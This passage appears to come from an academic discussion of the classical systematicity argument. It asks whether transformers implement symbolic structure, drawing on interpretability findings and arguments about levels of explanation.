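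Wu and colleagues make the narrower claim that their transformer learned to use its residual stream as memory with addresses, like a computer's, although nobody had built variable binding into it. Classical theorists have often said that binding variables requires such memory. Wu and colleagues' interventions support their claim for short programs. The finding counts against the idea that binding has to be built in, but an implementationalist could accept every result and say that training had produced a small Classical machine.

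Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, distinguish the computational level of explanation, which describes the problem a mind solves and the ideal solution, from the algorithmic level, which describes the steps and representations the mind uses. They think the old evidence for symbols in human minds at the algorithmic level has become weaker, because networks now show similar abilities. They still see a gap between networks and people, but a smaller one than before. They argue that symbols remain useful at the computational level, partly because networks learn these abilities from language, code and other data that symbolic systems generate.

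This is a good reply to part of the 1988 argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred constituents from systematic behaviour because they saw no other explanation for it. A network that behaved systematically without constituents would undermine that inference, but one that became systematic by forming the structures McCoy and colleagues describe could support it. Behaviour can't distinguish these cases, so evidence from inside the networks matters to both sides. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also need to work out when one kind of system counts as implementing another.

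Several of the disagreements are empirical. Researchers could give Goodale and Mascarenhas's queries to people and to the latest language models. They could also keep a word out of one grammatical position in a network's training data, not just in the data used to fit a formula to the network. They could then check whether the network represents the new combination in the usual way and uses it correctly.

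Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the results. For Fodor and McLaughlin, a part has to be physically present alongside the whole, so parts that exist only within a sum don't qualify, however reliably researchers can edit them. For van Gelder, a representation has a kind of compositionality if its parts can be recovered. There is a similar problem over what counts as an explanation of systematicity. If the explanation has to come from the architecture alone, even a perfectly systematic transformer wouldn't provide one, because the same architecture trained on different data could have large gaps. If training can be part of the explanation, researchers can look for one by finding out which data and training methods reliably make networks systematic.
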